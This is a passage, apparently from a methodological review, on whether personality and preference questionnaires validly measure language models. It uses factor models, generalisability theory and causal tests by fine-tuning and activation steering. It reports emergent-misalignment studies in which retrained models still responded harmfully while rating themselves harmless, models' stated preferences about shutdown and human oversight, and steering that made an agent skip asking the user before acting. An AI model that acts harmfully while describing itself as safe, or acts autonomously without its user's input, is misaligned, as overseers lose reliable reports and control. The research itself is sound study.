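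The researchers suspected that the models already assumed a left-leaning asker. When asked who was probably asking the questions, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most divisive questions, they said 75 per cent of the time that this person wanted to hear the answer typical of Democrats. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the change in its answers does not depend on that account. The change shows that a score from one neutral-looking prompt partly reflects the setting. The model may still have a default position, just as a person who softens an opinion in mixed company still has one.

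### Would people do better?

Questionnaires predict people's behaviour only modestly. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that correlations between personality questionnaires and behaviour rarely exceed about 0.30. Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour. People's self-ratings do not agree much better with other people's ratings of them. In Carroll's data, self-ratings and peers' ratings correlated at 0.39. By this standard, the chatbots studied by Zou and colleagues did about as well as people on most traits and better on agreeableness. The results are good evidence that agreement between questionnaires is a poor guide to how users will see a chatbot, but they give little reason to think that chatbots describe themselves less accurately than people do.

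The results of Contreras hold up better against this comparison, but only narrowly. If self-report and behaviour truly correlated at 0.30, noise in the human ratings would reduce the average correlation to about 0.20, just above the interval's upper end of 0.18. The data therefore rule out a strong average relation across the five traits, but not a weak one that is not far below what is normal in people. Among the individual traits, only guardedness has an interval entirely below what a true correlation of 0.30 would produce.

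Another objection to that result is that most of the prompts gave models no reason to be guarded. On the four prompts chosen for guardedness, self-report correlated 0.35 with people's ratings, and the correlation was positive for each prompt. Four prompts are too few to establish a relation, and the result was not significant after correction for testing five traits, but it is still unsafe to conclude that models' descriptions of their own caution are worthless. For responsiveness, the same analysis gave -0.42, but the human ratings on those four prompts had a reliability of about zero. The tasks used by Han and colleagues are open to a similar objection, since psychologists expect a broad trait to predict average behaviour over many situations better than it predicts a single act.

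Song and colleagues tested their measure in people and found that questionnaire scores predicted which answers new participants identified with. This gives some reason to expect a similar link in models. But saying that an answer resembles one's own thinking is another form of self-report, so the test doesn't show how well people's scores would predict what they write.

None of these replies affects the finding that models can answer questionnaires consistently without the scores predicting much else. Studies using human ratings, text counts and answer probabilities all found this, both for traits chosen for people and for traits chosen for models. The finding that models' political answers change with the question's format and who is asking also stands, because the researchers asked about the same propositions each time and didn't have to choose a task that brings out a trait.

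A better test of whether models' self-reports are less accurate than people's would need more prompts for each trait, more human ratings and many more models. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, the value observed for verbosity.

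## Separating trait variance from method variance

Campbell and Fiske's comparisons show whether measures of one trait agree better than measures that only share a method, but not how much of the variance comes from the trait and how much from the method. Factor models can estimate both amounts, but they need hundreds of respondents. Generalisability theory can work with fewer, and Hung has used it to estimate how much a language model's apparent preferences depend on how a researcher asks about them.

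### A factor for every trait and every method

The most direct approach is the correlated-trait, correlated-method model, in which each score has two sources besides error:

score = average + *a* × trait + *b* × method + error.

Here *a* and *b* are loadings. If the researcher standardises all the variables, *a*² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait, and *b*² is the share that comes from the method. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods, but traits may not correlate with methods. The predicted covariances are those of an ordinary CFA with an extra term:

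Σ = Λ₁Ψ₁Λ₁′ + Λ₂Ψ₂Λ₂′ + Θ.

The first term contains the loadings and correlations of the traits, and the second contains those of the methods.

Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that a "method factor" varies across respondents, not methods, so it is an additional trait that affects how someone responds to one method. In an oral exam, this trait might be speaking skill. When language models answer rating scales, it might be each model's tendency to choose high numbers.

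As with any CFA, the data must contain more variances and covariances than the factor model has parameters:

| Design | Variances and covariances | Loadings | Error variances | Correlations between factors | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traits, 2 methods | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 traits, 3 methods | 45 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 5 traits, 2 methods | 55 | 20 | 10 | 11 | 41 |
| 6 traits, 3 methods | 171 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

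With two traits and two methods, the factor model has 14 unknowns and only 10 known quantities. Infinitely many sets of estimates fit equally well, so the model is not identified. Three traits and three methods leave 12 degrees of freedom.

The factor model needs at least three methods as well as a large enough count. Serapio-García and colleagues measured five traits but used only two inventories, so their design has too few methods. Zhang and colleagues measured six traits in three ways, which meets both conditions.

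### Why the software fails even when the factor model is correct

Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix shows the difficulty. On average, its correlations are 0.57 for the same trait measured by different methods, 0.55 for different traits measured by the same method, and 0.22 when both differ. Suppose for simplicity that all nine measures have the same two loadings. The factor model then predicts that

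- 0.57 = *a*² + *b*² × correlation between methods,
- 0.55 = *a*² × correlation between traits + *b*²,
- 0.22 = *a*² × correlation between traits + *b*² × correlation between methods.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so they have many solutions. Two of them are:

| Solution | Trait share | Method share | Error share | Correlation between traits | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
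| Unrelated methods | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.39 | 0 |
| Unrelated traits | 35% | 55% | 10% | 0 | 0.40 |

Both solutions reproduce the three averages exactly, as do all the solutions in between, so a researcher could conclude either that the scores mostly reflect traits or that they mostly reflect methods. In real data the loadings differ, which in principle singles out one solution. But if they differ only a little, the data contain little information about which solution is right, and random error can push the estimates to impossible values, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

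Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tested how often software fitting the correlated-trait, correlated-method model finds a solution without impossible values. They built 255 matrices from four surveys of the same 1,556 boys, treating each occasion as a method. The software found such a solution for only 24 per cent of these matrices and for 22 per cent of 180 simulated ones. Half of the simulated matrices were generated from the model itself. Even if every success had occurred in that half, the software would have failed for more than half of the matrices where the model was correct.

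In the real data, the software never found a proper solution with few measures and a small sample, but it found one for all three sets of variables when the analysis used seven traits, four occasions and all 1,556 boys.

### Simpler factor models

The correlated-uniqueness model replaces method factors with correlated errors among measures that share a method. In Marsh and Bailey's tests, it gave proper solutions for 99 per cent of the real matrices and 96 per cent of the simulated ones. It does so by assuming that different methods are unrelated, which always leads to the first row of the table above. If the second row were true, the model would overstate the trait's share by 22 percentage points.

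The error was much smaller in the simulations, where the correlated-uniqueness model overestimated trait loadings by about 0.02 on average, but the simulated methods had fairly weak effects. The assumption is riskier when a language model answers two self-report questionnaires, because anything that affects how it describes itself will affect both.

Eid introduced the method-minus-one model in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*. The researcher chooses one method as the reference and gives it no method factor. Each trait factor then represents the trait as the reference method measures it, and the other methods' factors capture what the reference cannot predict. The model therefore cannot separate trait from method within the reference, and choosing a different reference can change the results.

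This drawback may be acceptable for language models. With human ratings of behaviour as the reference, the estimates would show how much of a self-report reflects what people observe. But any bias the raters share would count as part of the trait.

The appropriate factor model also depends on the kind of method. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, which the researcher could have drawn at random from a larger set, from structurally different ones. Paraphrases of a question are interchangeable, while a questionnaire and human raters are structurally different. Geiser and colleagues suspected that choosing the wrong model causes some of the estimation problems.

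No published study seems to have fitted any of these three factor models to data from language models. Sühr and colleagues tried a simpler model that added an acquiescence factor to the three facets of each BFI-2 trait, as the questionnaire's creators had done for people. The estimation did not converge for any of the language models they tested.

Meyer and colleagues came closest by splitting each answer into a trait and a response bias, which amounts to a factor model with one trait and one method. This model works with only 56 language models because they fixed the loadings in advance. Every item loads 1 on the bias and either 1 or -1 on the trait, depending on its keying. The covariance between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages is then the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

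### Testing the comparisons without method factors

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) make Campbell and Fiske's comparisons more precise in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items and fit an ordinary CFA with one factor per combination. The correlations between these factors form an MTMM matrix without random error. The software calculates each comparison as a difference between correlations, with a standard error, so researchers can test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Estimation rarely fails, because no item has to load on both a trait factor and a method factor.

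Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade pupils in four countries. The traits are self-concept (how good pupils think they are at a subject), two kinds of motivation, aspirations and achievement, and five school subjects serve as the methods. The same trait correlated 0.43 on average across subjects, while different traits in different subjects correlated 0.15, a difference of 0.28 with a standard error of 0.003. Different traits in the same subject correlated 0.39, so the margin for Campbell and Fiske's third requirement was only 0.04, and for mathematics it was zero.

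The same three averages also divide the variance. The last column applies the calculation to Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Pupils | Invented matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all traits and methods | Correlation when both differ | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Specific to the trait | Same-trait correlation minus the first row | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Specific to the method | Same-method correlation minus the first row | 0.24 | 0.33 |
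| Everything else | 1 minus the other rows | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The first row shows the variance that the factor models had to assign to either traits or methods. Reporting it separately avoids an arbitrary choice, but we still don't know its source. In language models, it could come from a general tendency to make a good impression.

In the last row, the pupils' 0.33 consists of effects specific to one combination of trait and method, because their correlations contain no random error. For example, a pupil may enjoy biology more than we would expect from how much they enjoy school and how they feel about biology in general. Marsh and colleagues note that the usual factor models cannot detect such interactions because they only add trait and method effects together.

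Applying this approach to language models would require a large sample. Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 respondents, preferably with at least three traits, three methods and three items for each combination. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 language models, but from only 49 families. If the intraclass correlation within families were 0.5, the design effect would be about 3, making the sample equivalent to roughly 80 independent models.

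A good matrix should also include human ratings of behaviour. With 12 rated responses per model, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a study of 200 language models would need about 2,400 rated responses, which is expensive but possible. Finding 200 language models that are independent and differ enough in the trait seems harder. Personas are easier to obtain. Zhang and colleagues already have 200 personas based on chatbot users, close to the guideline, but results from personas would only show how well a language model portrays people.

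### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as one sample from all the measurements the researcher could have taken. The conditions that could have varied, such as the question format or the occasion, are called facets. An analysis of variance estimates how much each facet, and each combination of facets, contributes to the differences between scores.

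A variance-components model has far fewer parameters than a factor model because it has no loadings and estimates one number for each source of variance, however many measures there are. It also doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, so the calculation works even with five respondents. But the researcher has to assume that the methods are a random sample of those that could have been used, and that the same variance components apply throughout.

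Estimates from generalisability theory can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five language models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that manages a model's prompts and steps). It reports a generalisability coefficient, which here is the share of variance in the models' average scores that should carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data cannot show whether the models' ranking would mostly hold under other test conditions or not carry over at all.

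### How far a preference depends on the question

Hung's study, from August 2026, applies this theory to the preferences of language models. The 15 outcomes all bear on a model's possible welfare and include shutdown, repetitive work, criticism and human oversight. Eight models answered about every outcome in five formats, or instruments, five times each:

| Instrument | What the model does |
|---|---|
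| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it would choose |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until the attached outcome, described in numbers, becomes too intense |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the intensity described in words |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another |

The scores have different units, so the study first gave each model's scores on each instrument the same average and spread. The analysis also needs a score in every cell, and only five of the eight models had one. For these five, the variance divided as follows:

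| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Rankings of the outcomes that all models and instruments share |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Changes in the ranking with the instrument, the same for all models |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's own preferences, whatever the instrument |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Preferences that one model shows on one instrument |
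| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between repeats of the same question |

The first two rows do not distinguish one model from another. Of the variance that does, apart from the residual, the share that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

Some instrument dependence would appear even if all five instruments measured the same preferences, because some are less precise than others. Hung simulated 200 such studies, in which instrument dependence averaged 0.278 and never exceeded 0.442. Leaving any one instrument or model out of the real data gave values between 0.784 and 0.934, so no single instrument or model is responsible for the result.

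The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a model's measured preferences that should reappear with other instruments and new repeats. Averaging over instruments and repeats reduces the terms that depend on them. With five of each, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 / 5 + 0.3279 / 25) = 0.348.

With one instrument and one repeat, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051.

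Asking the same question more often does little to raise the coefficient. Even unlimited repeats would bring it to only 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.12, for a single instrument and 0.42 for five. Adding instruments helps more, but with five repeats of each, it would take about 38 instruments to reach 0.80, the usual standard for decisions about an individual. That number is a rough estimate because it is projected from five models.

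### Which instruments agree, and on what

Forced choice and self-prediction produced almost identical rankings of the outcomes (correlation 0.99), and the numerical and verbal ramps correlated 0.86 with each other. But forced choice correlated only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and -0.29 with the verbal ramp. The instruments therefore agreed when their questions were nearly the same, much as two self-report questionnaires agree with each other.

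Unlike the correlations in an MTMM matrix, these are calculated across 15 outcomes after averaging all eight models, so they do not directly show whether the instruments rank the models in the same way. They are also imprecise. With 15 outcomes, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.01 between forced choice and the numerical ramp runs from about -0.5 to 0.5, so the data do not exclude moderate agreement.

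The similar formats also affect the estimate of 38 instruments. The theory treats the five instruments as independent draws from all possible instruments, but forced choice and self-prediction are nearly the same instrument. A researcher who reached 38 by writing more versions of the same question would raise the coefficient without learning whether the preference appears in other kinds of question.

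Human oversight was the main exception, with a coefficient of 0.894 when Hung analysed the outcomes separately. The coefficients for attitudes to criticism (0.769) and to the properties of a successor model (0.746) were also reasonably high, but the coefficient for shutdown was only 0.305. For human oversight, the variance between models was 0.154, compared with 0.047 for the combination of model and instrument and 0.223 for repeats.

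With five models, even the result for oversight is uncertain. A rough calculation from these components gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 0.99. Oversight is also the best of 15 results, but differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so selection alone is unlikely to explain it. The coefficient shows that models differ in how acceptable they find oversight relative to the other outcomes, and that these differences are largely consistent across instruments. It doesn't show whether models welcome oversight. A single question asked once would have a coefficient of only 0.36.

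### How much of this is method variance?

The three excluded models were Claude, Llama and Hermes. Claude refused 18 per cent of the questions, and its exchange rates were all zero. Claude's exclusion matters because its developer, Anthropic, had committed to asking its models about their preferences before retiring them and to publishing the answers. Hung's results suggest that such answers will depend heavily on the questions, but the estimates exclude Claude.

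Rescaling the scores removed every overall difference between models. If one model found all 15 outcomes more acceptable than another did, the analysis could not show it, even if all five instruments agreed. So the 87.6 per cent applies only to how models order the outcomes. Rescaling also removed any general habit of giving high or low answers, so such a habit can't explain the disagreement between instruments.

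Hung also concedes that the verbal ramp might run in the wrong direction, since the study had to supply new wording for its favourable end and both negative correlations involve it. Reversing only this instrument would make it agree slightly better with forced choice, but it would also change its correlation with the numerical ramp, the instrument it most resembles, from 0.86 to -0.86. An error of direction therefore seems unlikely to explain the lack of agreement.

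It is harder to say whether the instruments measure the same construct. In a forced choice, the model picks the state it prefers. In a ramp, the model is told to collect as many points as possible, so the level at which it stops also depends on how strictly it follows instructions. In an exchange rate task, the model has to value one outcome in terms of another. People are inconsistent across such formats too, and sometimes choose one bet while putting a higher price on the other. The study did not test people, so we don't know how unusual a coefficient of 0.348 is.

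If the instruments measure different things, part of the 87.6 per cent is real variance in several constructs rather than method variance. An analysis of variance cannot separate these possibilities, because it shows only that a model's ranking changed with the instrument. Either way, a claim that a model "prefers" one outcome to another is incomplete without the name of the instrument.

### Coherent preferences within one format

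The best-known evidence that language models have preferences comes from forced choice. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of described states and estimated a utility for each state from the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that each state's appeal varies randomly around its utility and that the respondent picks whichever state appeals more at the time. If the random variation is the same for every pair, a language model that chooses A over B 84 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, should choose A over C about 98 per cent of the time. The more closely one set of utilities reproduces all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

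Hung reports that Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. The test of coherence is demanding because, with 15 outcomes, 15 utilities have to account for the choices in all 105 pairs. Random answers would fail it. So would a habit of picking the first option, if the researcher also presents each pair in reverse order. The increase in coherence with size also suggests that the models have learned something systematic.

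What they have learned may still be specific to forced choice. Hung used the same forced-choice prompt, and the resulting ranking of outcomes hardly agreed with the rankings from the ramps. Forced choices can be coherent and still disagree with another method, just as a questionnaire can have a high alpha and fail to predict behaviour. A model could also make coherent choices without any preferences of its own if it had learned which outcomes people usually describe as better, and a larger model would probably do this more consistently.

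*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson et al., 2025) found less coherence with a different instrument, a set of trade-off scenarios written for AI models. It found coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category, and none at all in 54.2 per cent. The two studies also used different models and outcomes, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Hung's design held models and outcomes fixed and could have settled this, but the study did not calculate the rate of coherence for each instrument. Hung also planned a task in which preferred outcomes would carry real penalties and rewards but never ran it, so there is no evidence yet on which of the five formats best predicts what a model would do.

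## Testing whether an internal disposition causes the answers

Correlations don't show what produces a language model's answers. Suppose a questionnaire about caution produced a perfect multitrait-multimethod matrix, and its factor model fitted the answers of hundreds of independent language models. The models would then differ in something that several methods detect and that is distinct from the other traits in the matrix. A model might still rate itself as cautious only because it was trained on many statements that AI assistants are careful, and not because it tends to act cautiously. Psychologists can rarely settle such questions by experiment, because they can't give a person a new disposition. Researchers can give one to a language model by training it further or by changing its internal activity while it runs.

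### Validity as a cause and validity as an argument

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test scores.

On this definition, a test does not measure an attribute just because the two are highly correlated. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, illustrates an earlier version of the argument with thunder and lightning. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning correlate almost perfectly, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. But a device that records thunder does not measure lightning, because the lightning's intensity has no effect on its readings.

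A high correlation isn't necessary for measurement either. A metre stick measures length even when all the rods are equally long and its readings can't correlate with anything. So although language models hardly differ on the Big Five, a questionnaire's scores might still reflect a difference in agreeableness if somebody created one.

A test can also be valid for several attributes at once. The height of grass depends on the genetic quality of the seed, but if a gardener has just mown half the lawn, it also depends on the mowing. Similarly, questionnaire scores could depend on models' traits and still mislead anyone comparing models, if the models differ mainly in response bias.

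*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. The psychometrician Michael Kane turned a similar view into a procedure. The researcher writes out each step from the answers to the conclusion and checks its assumptions, because one bad step undermines the conclusion. For a questionnaire about caution, the researcher might first infer from the model's answers how it would answer other wordings, then infer how it would handle risky requests, and finally decide to release it.

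Borsboom objects that this view neglects the simple question of whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test could consist of a single instruction to write down a number between 70 and 130. On this view, the interpretation that its scores measure no psychological attribute is valid because it is well supported, but nobody would call the test itself valid.

The causal definition also counts a questionnaire as valid even if the attribute has only a tiny effect on the scores, though such a questionnaire would be useless for deciding whether to release a model. Borsboom accepts this consequence and treats measurement quality as a separate question.

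In practice, the two accounts lead to similar research. Messick thought experimental manipulations probably reveal more about what scores mean than patterns of correlation do, and that studying the processes behind the answers might reveal the most. Borsboom and colleagues also want researchers who validate a test to study how the attribute affects the scores.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

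Suppose a researcher gives many models two caution questionnaires, and an LLM judge rates how cautiously each model handles a set of requests. The questionnaires correlate 0.64 with each other, and each correlates 0.40 with the judge's ratings. A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 reproduces these figures exactly, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The factor could be any of the following:

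- **A disposition.** Some models are more cautious than others, and this affects both their answers and their behaviour.
- **A learned self-description.** Safety training makes models act more cautiously and separately teaches them to say that they are cautious. The factor is then the amount of training, which affects both, as the discharge affects both thunder and lightning.
- **A response style.** Some models are better at producing text that sounds responsible. They choose the responsible-sounding answers on questionnaires, and the judge rates their responses highly for the same reason.

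Adding models or questionnaires would not help if every new measure depends on the same factor. A matrix with several traits offers some protection against the third explanation but none against the second, because a model can learn a separate description of itself for each trait.

Only the first explanation predicts that a model's questionnaire scores would rise if someone made the model more cautious and changed nothing else.

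### Why trait adjectives are a weak test

The easiest way to change a model's score is to describe the trait in the prompt, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with graded adjectives. But a prompt that calls the model "extremely talkative" practically contains the answer to the item "Is talkative". The model only has to recognise that the two phrases mean the same thing, so its score would rise under any of the three explanations.

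Measuring behaviour as well doesn't solve the problem, because "extremely talkative" is also an instruction to write more. When the adjective doesn't make clear what to do, the prompt's effect on behaviour can disappear, as it did for sycophancy when Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable.

A better manipulation would change what the model does without naming the trait.

### Training a known difference into a model

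Psychologists often check a test on groups that ought to differ. Messick gives the example of impulse control, on which scores should increase from childhood to young adulthood. But children and adults also differ in many other ways. A researcher can fine-tune copies of one language model, training each copy further on a small set of examples. The copies are identical beforehand, so any systematic difference afterwards must come from the training.

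The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025). According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked what their predisposition was when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking", although their training had only shown them examples of the behaviour.

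Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey also summarises, made the test harder by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each attribute of the options. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from what they had read about people or AI assistants.

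Binder and colleagues had found something similar in *Looking Inward* (2024). Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. However, these models were trained to predict themselves, so the result may not apply to a model that has only been given a personality questionnaire.

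Models can learn to describe themselves accurately with very little training. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) achieved this with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common method that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. But the ability was specific to each task, and the models represented it separately for different tasks. A model that correctly reports its risk-taking with lotteries might therefore be wrong about its risk-taking elsewhere, so these results are weak evidence that questionnaires can measure broad traits.

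#### Models that rate themselves as harmful

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested a broader disposition, emergent misalignment. Earlier studies had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

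At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how harmful the models' responses were to 320 provocative prompts, as rated by an LLM judge
- how often the models chose the harmful option when asked what they would prefer to do
- how harmful the models rated themselves, averaged over four question formats.

| Stage | Harmful responses | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
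|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.00 | Near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.79 across all 15 versions of the models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it, though they recommend doing so only alongside behavioural tests.

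A response style could explain part of the result. The trivia training taught the models to answer questions wrongly, and a model with this habit would also pick "harmful" when asked whether it is harmless or harmful. This would explain why the trivia models chose harmful intentions nearly five times as often as the code models, although their responses were less than twice as harmful. It doesn't explain why the code models' self-ratings rose too. But the code models often produced irrelevant output, such as more code, and in two of the four formats the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5, which alone would raise an average that started near zero.

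The smaller models are a clearer problem for the causal claim. After training on correct trivia answers, the full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The average for the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, judging by the published averages, yet their average self-rating can't have been above 0.21. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have concluded that the retraining had worked. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, these models could respond harmfully without describing themselves as harmful, which suggests that their behavior and self-descriptions are partly separate.

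The experiment is also a poor test of discriminant validity, because nearly every score moved. The models rated themselves on six contrasts, including honest or dishonest and helpful or unhelpful, and their average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training. The trivia models also changed on a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty and purity. If training makes a model worse in every way, all these scores should change, so the experiment can't show that a scale measures one disposition rather than another. Training a narrower disposition, such as wordiness, would be more informative.

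Vaugrante and colleagues concede that the models may have learned during fine-tuning to describe themselves as misaligned, without any introspection. Researchers have to look inside the model to test this possibility.

### Changing activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, researchers often run the model on pairs of prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it, and subtract the average activations. They then add a multiple of the resulting vector while the model works:

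new activations = activations + *α* × *v*.

Here *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the trait. This method is called activation steering. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to behavioural traits such as sycophancy, and called the directions persona vectors.

Steering can have large effects on behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model through 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Steering towards autonomy reduced its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increased other actions from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other actions was about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01, 95 per cent interval 0.60 to 1.43).

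Yap found the directions with a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the activations whether a prompt called for a high or low level of a trait. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools explained 79.5 and 79.2 per cent of the variance. But only the tool-use direction made the model take more actions (*d* = 0.39). The risk direction reduced questions to the user without increasing other actions. So finding a "personality direction" that predicts a trait doesn't show that the direction causes the matching behaviour.

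It is less clear whether the five traits in this study were distinct. All five vectors mainly affected whether the model acted on its own or deferred to the user. Yap interprets this as a single underlying disposition, but used the same two counts, questions to the user and other actions, as the main outcomes for every trait. Differences between the traits that didn't affect those counts would have been hard to see. The Big Five may also overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the steering directions for the Big Five were not independent. If so, steering one trait will also change the scores for others.

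Researchers have to check that the model still works when steered, because above a strength of 5, the autonomy vector stopped it from using tools at all. They should also try adding a random vector of the same length, to make sure that the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

Yap measured behaviour but did not give the model a questionnaire. Frising and Balcells tested questionnaire answers in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). They steered a model with an extraversion vector and had it pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best method of deriving the vector, the model's choices moved steadily from one extreme to the other as the steering strength changed. Two other methods did not work reliably.

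Five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire the researchers had used to derive the vectors, so a shift in the answers to those is unsurprising, and the other five are a fairer test. When the prompt also described a character, the description largely determined the answers, regardless of the steering. This is another reason not to treat prompting as a substitute for an internal intervention.

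#### Do answers and behaviour change together?

Testing whether a disposition causes the answers requires measuring answers and behaviour under the same intervention. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) has nearly the right design. It steers a model that plays economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share. For each response, it records an LLM judge's rating of how strongly the text expresses the trait, how far the activations point in the trait's direction, and what the model chose. Adding a questionnaire would show whether steering changes scores and choices together.

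The closest existing evidence comes from the work on trained risk-taking. According to Lindsey, Wang and colleagues let a model learn to seek risks only through a steering vector, and could still detect that it was aware of the new tendency. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector reproduced nearly all of their fine-tuning's effect on behaviour. One internal change therefore seems able to affect both what a model does and how it describes itself.

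This still doesn't prove that the disposition causes the description. The vector might make anything to do with risk more likely, both in choices and in words. A steered model might then rate itself as risk-seeking, but give a cautious accountant the same rating. An easy way to test this would be to have the model rate other people as well as itself.

### Is there a trait to find?

The causal definition also requires the attribute to exist. Zierahn and colleagues doubt that models meet the six criteria for a personality trait, one of which is being internal. Some studies find coherent patterns in models' answers, but others suggest that models have a limited ability to assess themselves, or that their answers only reflect word probabilities learned from human text. Models also adapt to the user during a conversation, so their personality profiles drift.

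Sühr and colleagues add that psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave. They argue that the concept cannot simply be transferred to models without evidence that models have internal states that deserve to be called thinking or feeling. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* suggests that replacing the human traits may not make self-reports more accurate either.

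On a functional account, anything that functions as a trait is a trait. A model that keeps taking more risks than others across many situations is risk-seeking, whether or not it feels anything. Borsboom insists that attributes must be real, but one of his examples supports this view. Suppose we rate how aggressively Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse behave in five random minutes of film. Both characters are invented, but the measurement makes sense if differences in their overall aggressiveness produce differences in the minutes we sampled. Messick also thought that scores could describe objects and institutions as well as people.

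From this perspective, a language model can have a disposition even though its answers reflect a probability distribution over words. Everything it does comes from such distributions, so any disposition it has must show up in them. The instability is a better objection. If a short system prompt turns a cautious model into a reckless one, the disposition belongs at most to the model with a particular prompt.

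The functional account seems more useful to developers, who want to know what an assistant will do and can leave its feelings aside. But adopting it does not make the questionnaires valid, because a model can have a stable disposition that does not affect its answers.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zierahn and colleagues want researchers who look for traits specific to models to test their instruments for retest reliability, consistency across situations and measurement invariance, and someone with a functional view could ask for the same tests. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to use the word "personality" and partly about the empirical question of which dispositions persist when the prompt changes.

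### An experiment to separate the explanations

Risk-taking is a good disposition to start with, because researchers can score choices between gambles by a fixed rule and don't need a judge.

1. Make many copies of one model and divide them into four groups. Train the first group on risky choices, without any words for risk or personality. Train the second on statements that it likes taking risks, without any choices. Train the third to give high ratings to unrelated things, such as films and hotels. Train the fourth on the same amount of neutral text, as a control.
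2. Give every copy a risk questionnaire with as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, and scales for two unrelated traits. Then test its behaviour on new kinds of decision that do not resemble the training. Have it fill out the risk questionnaire for a described person as well.
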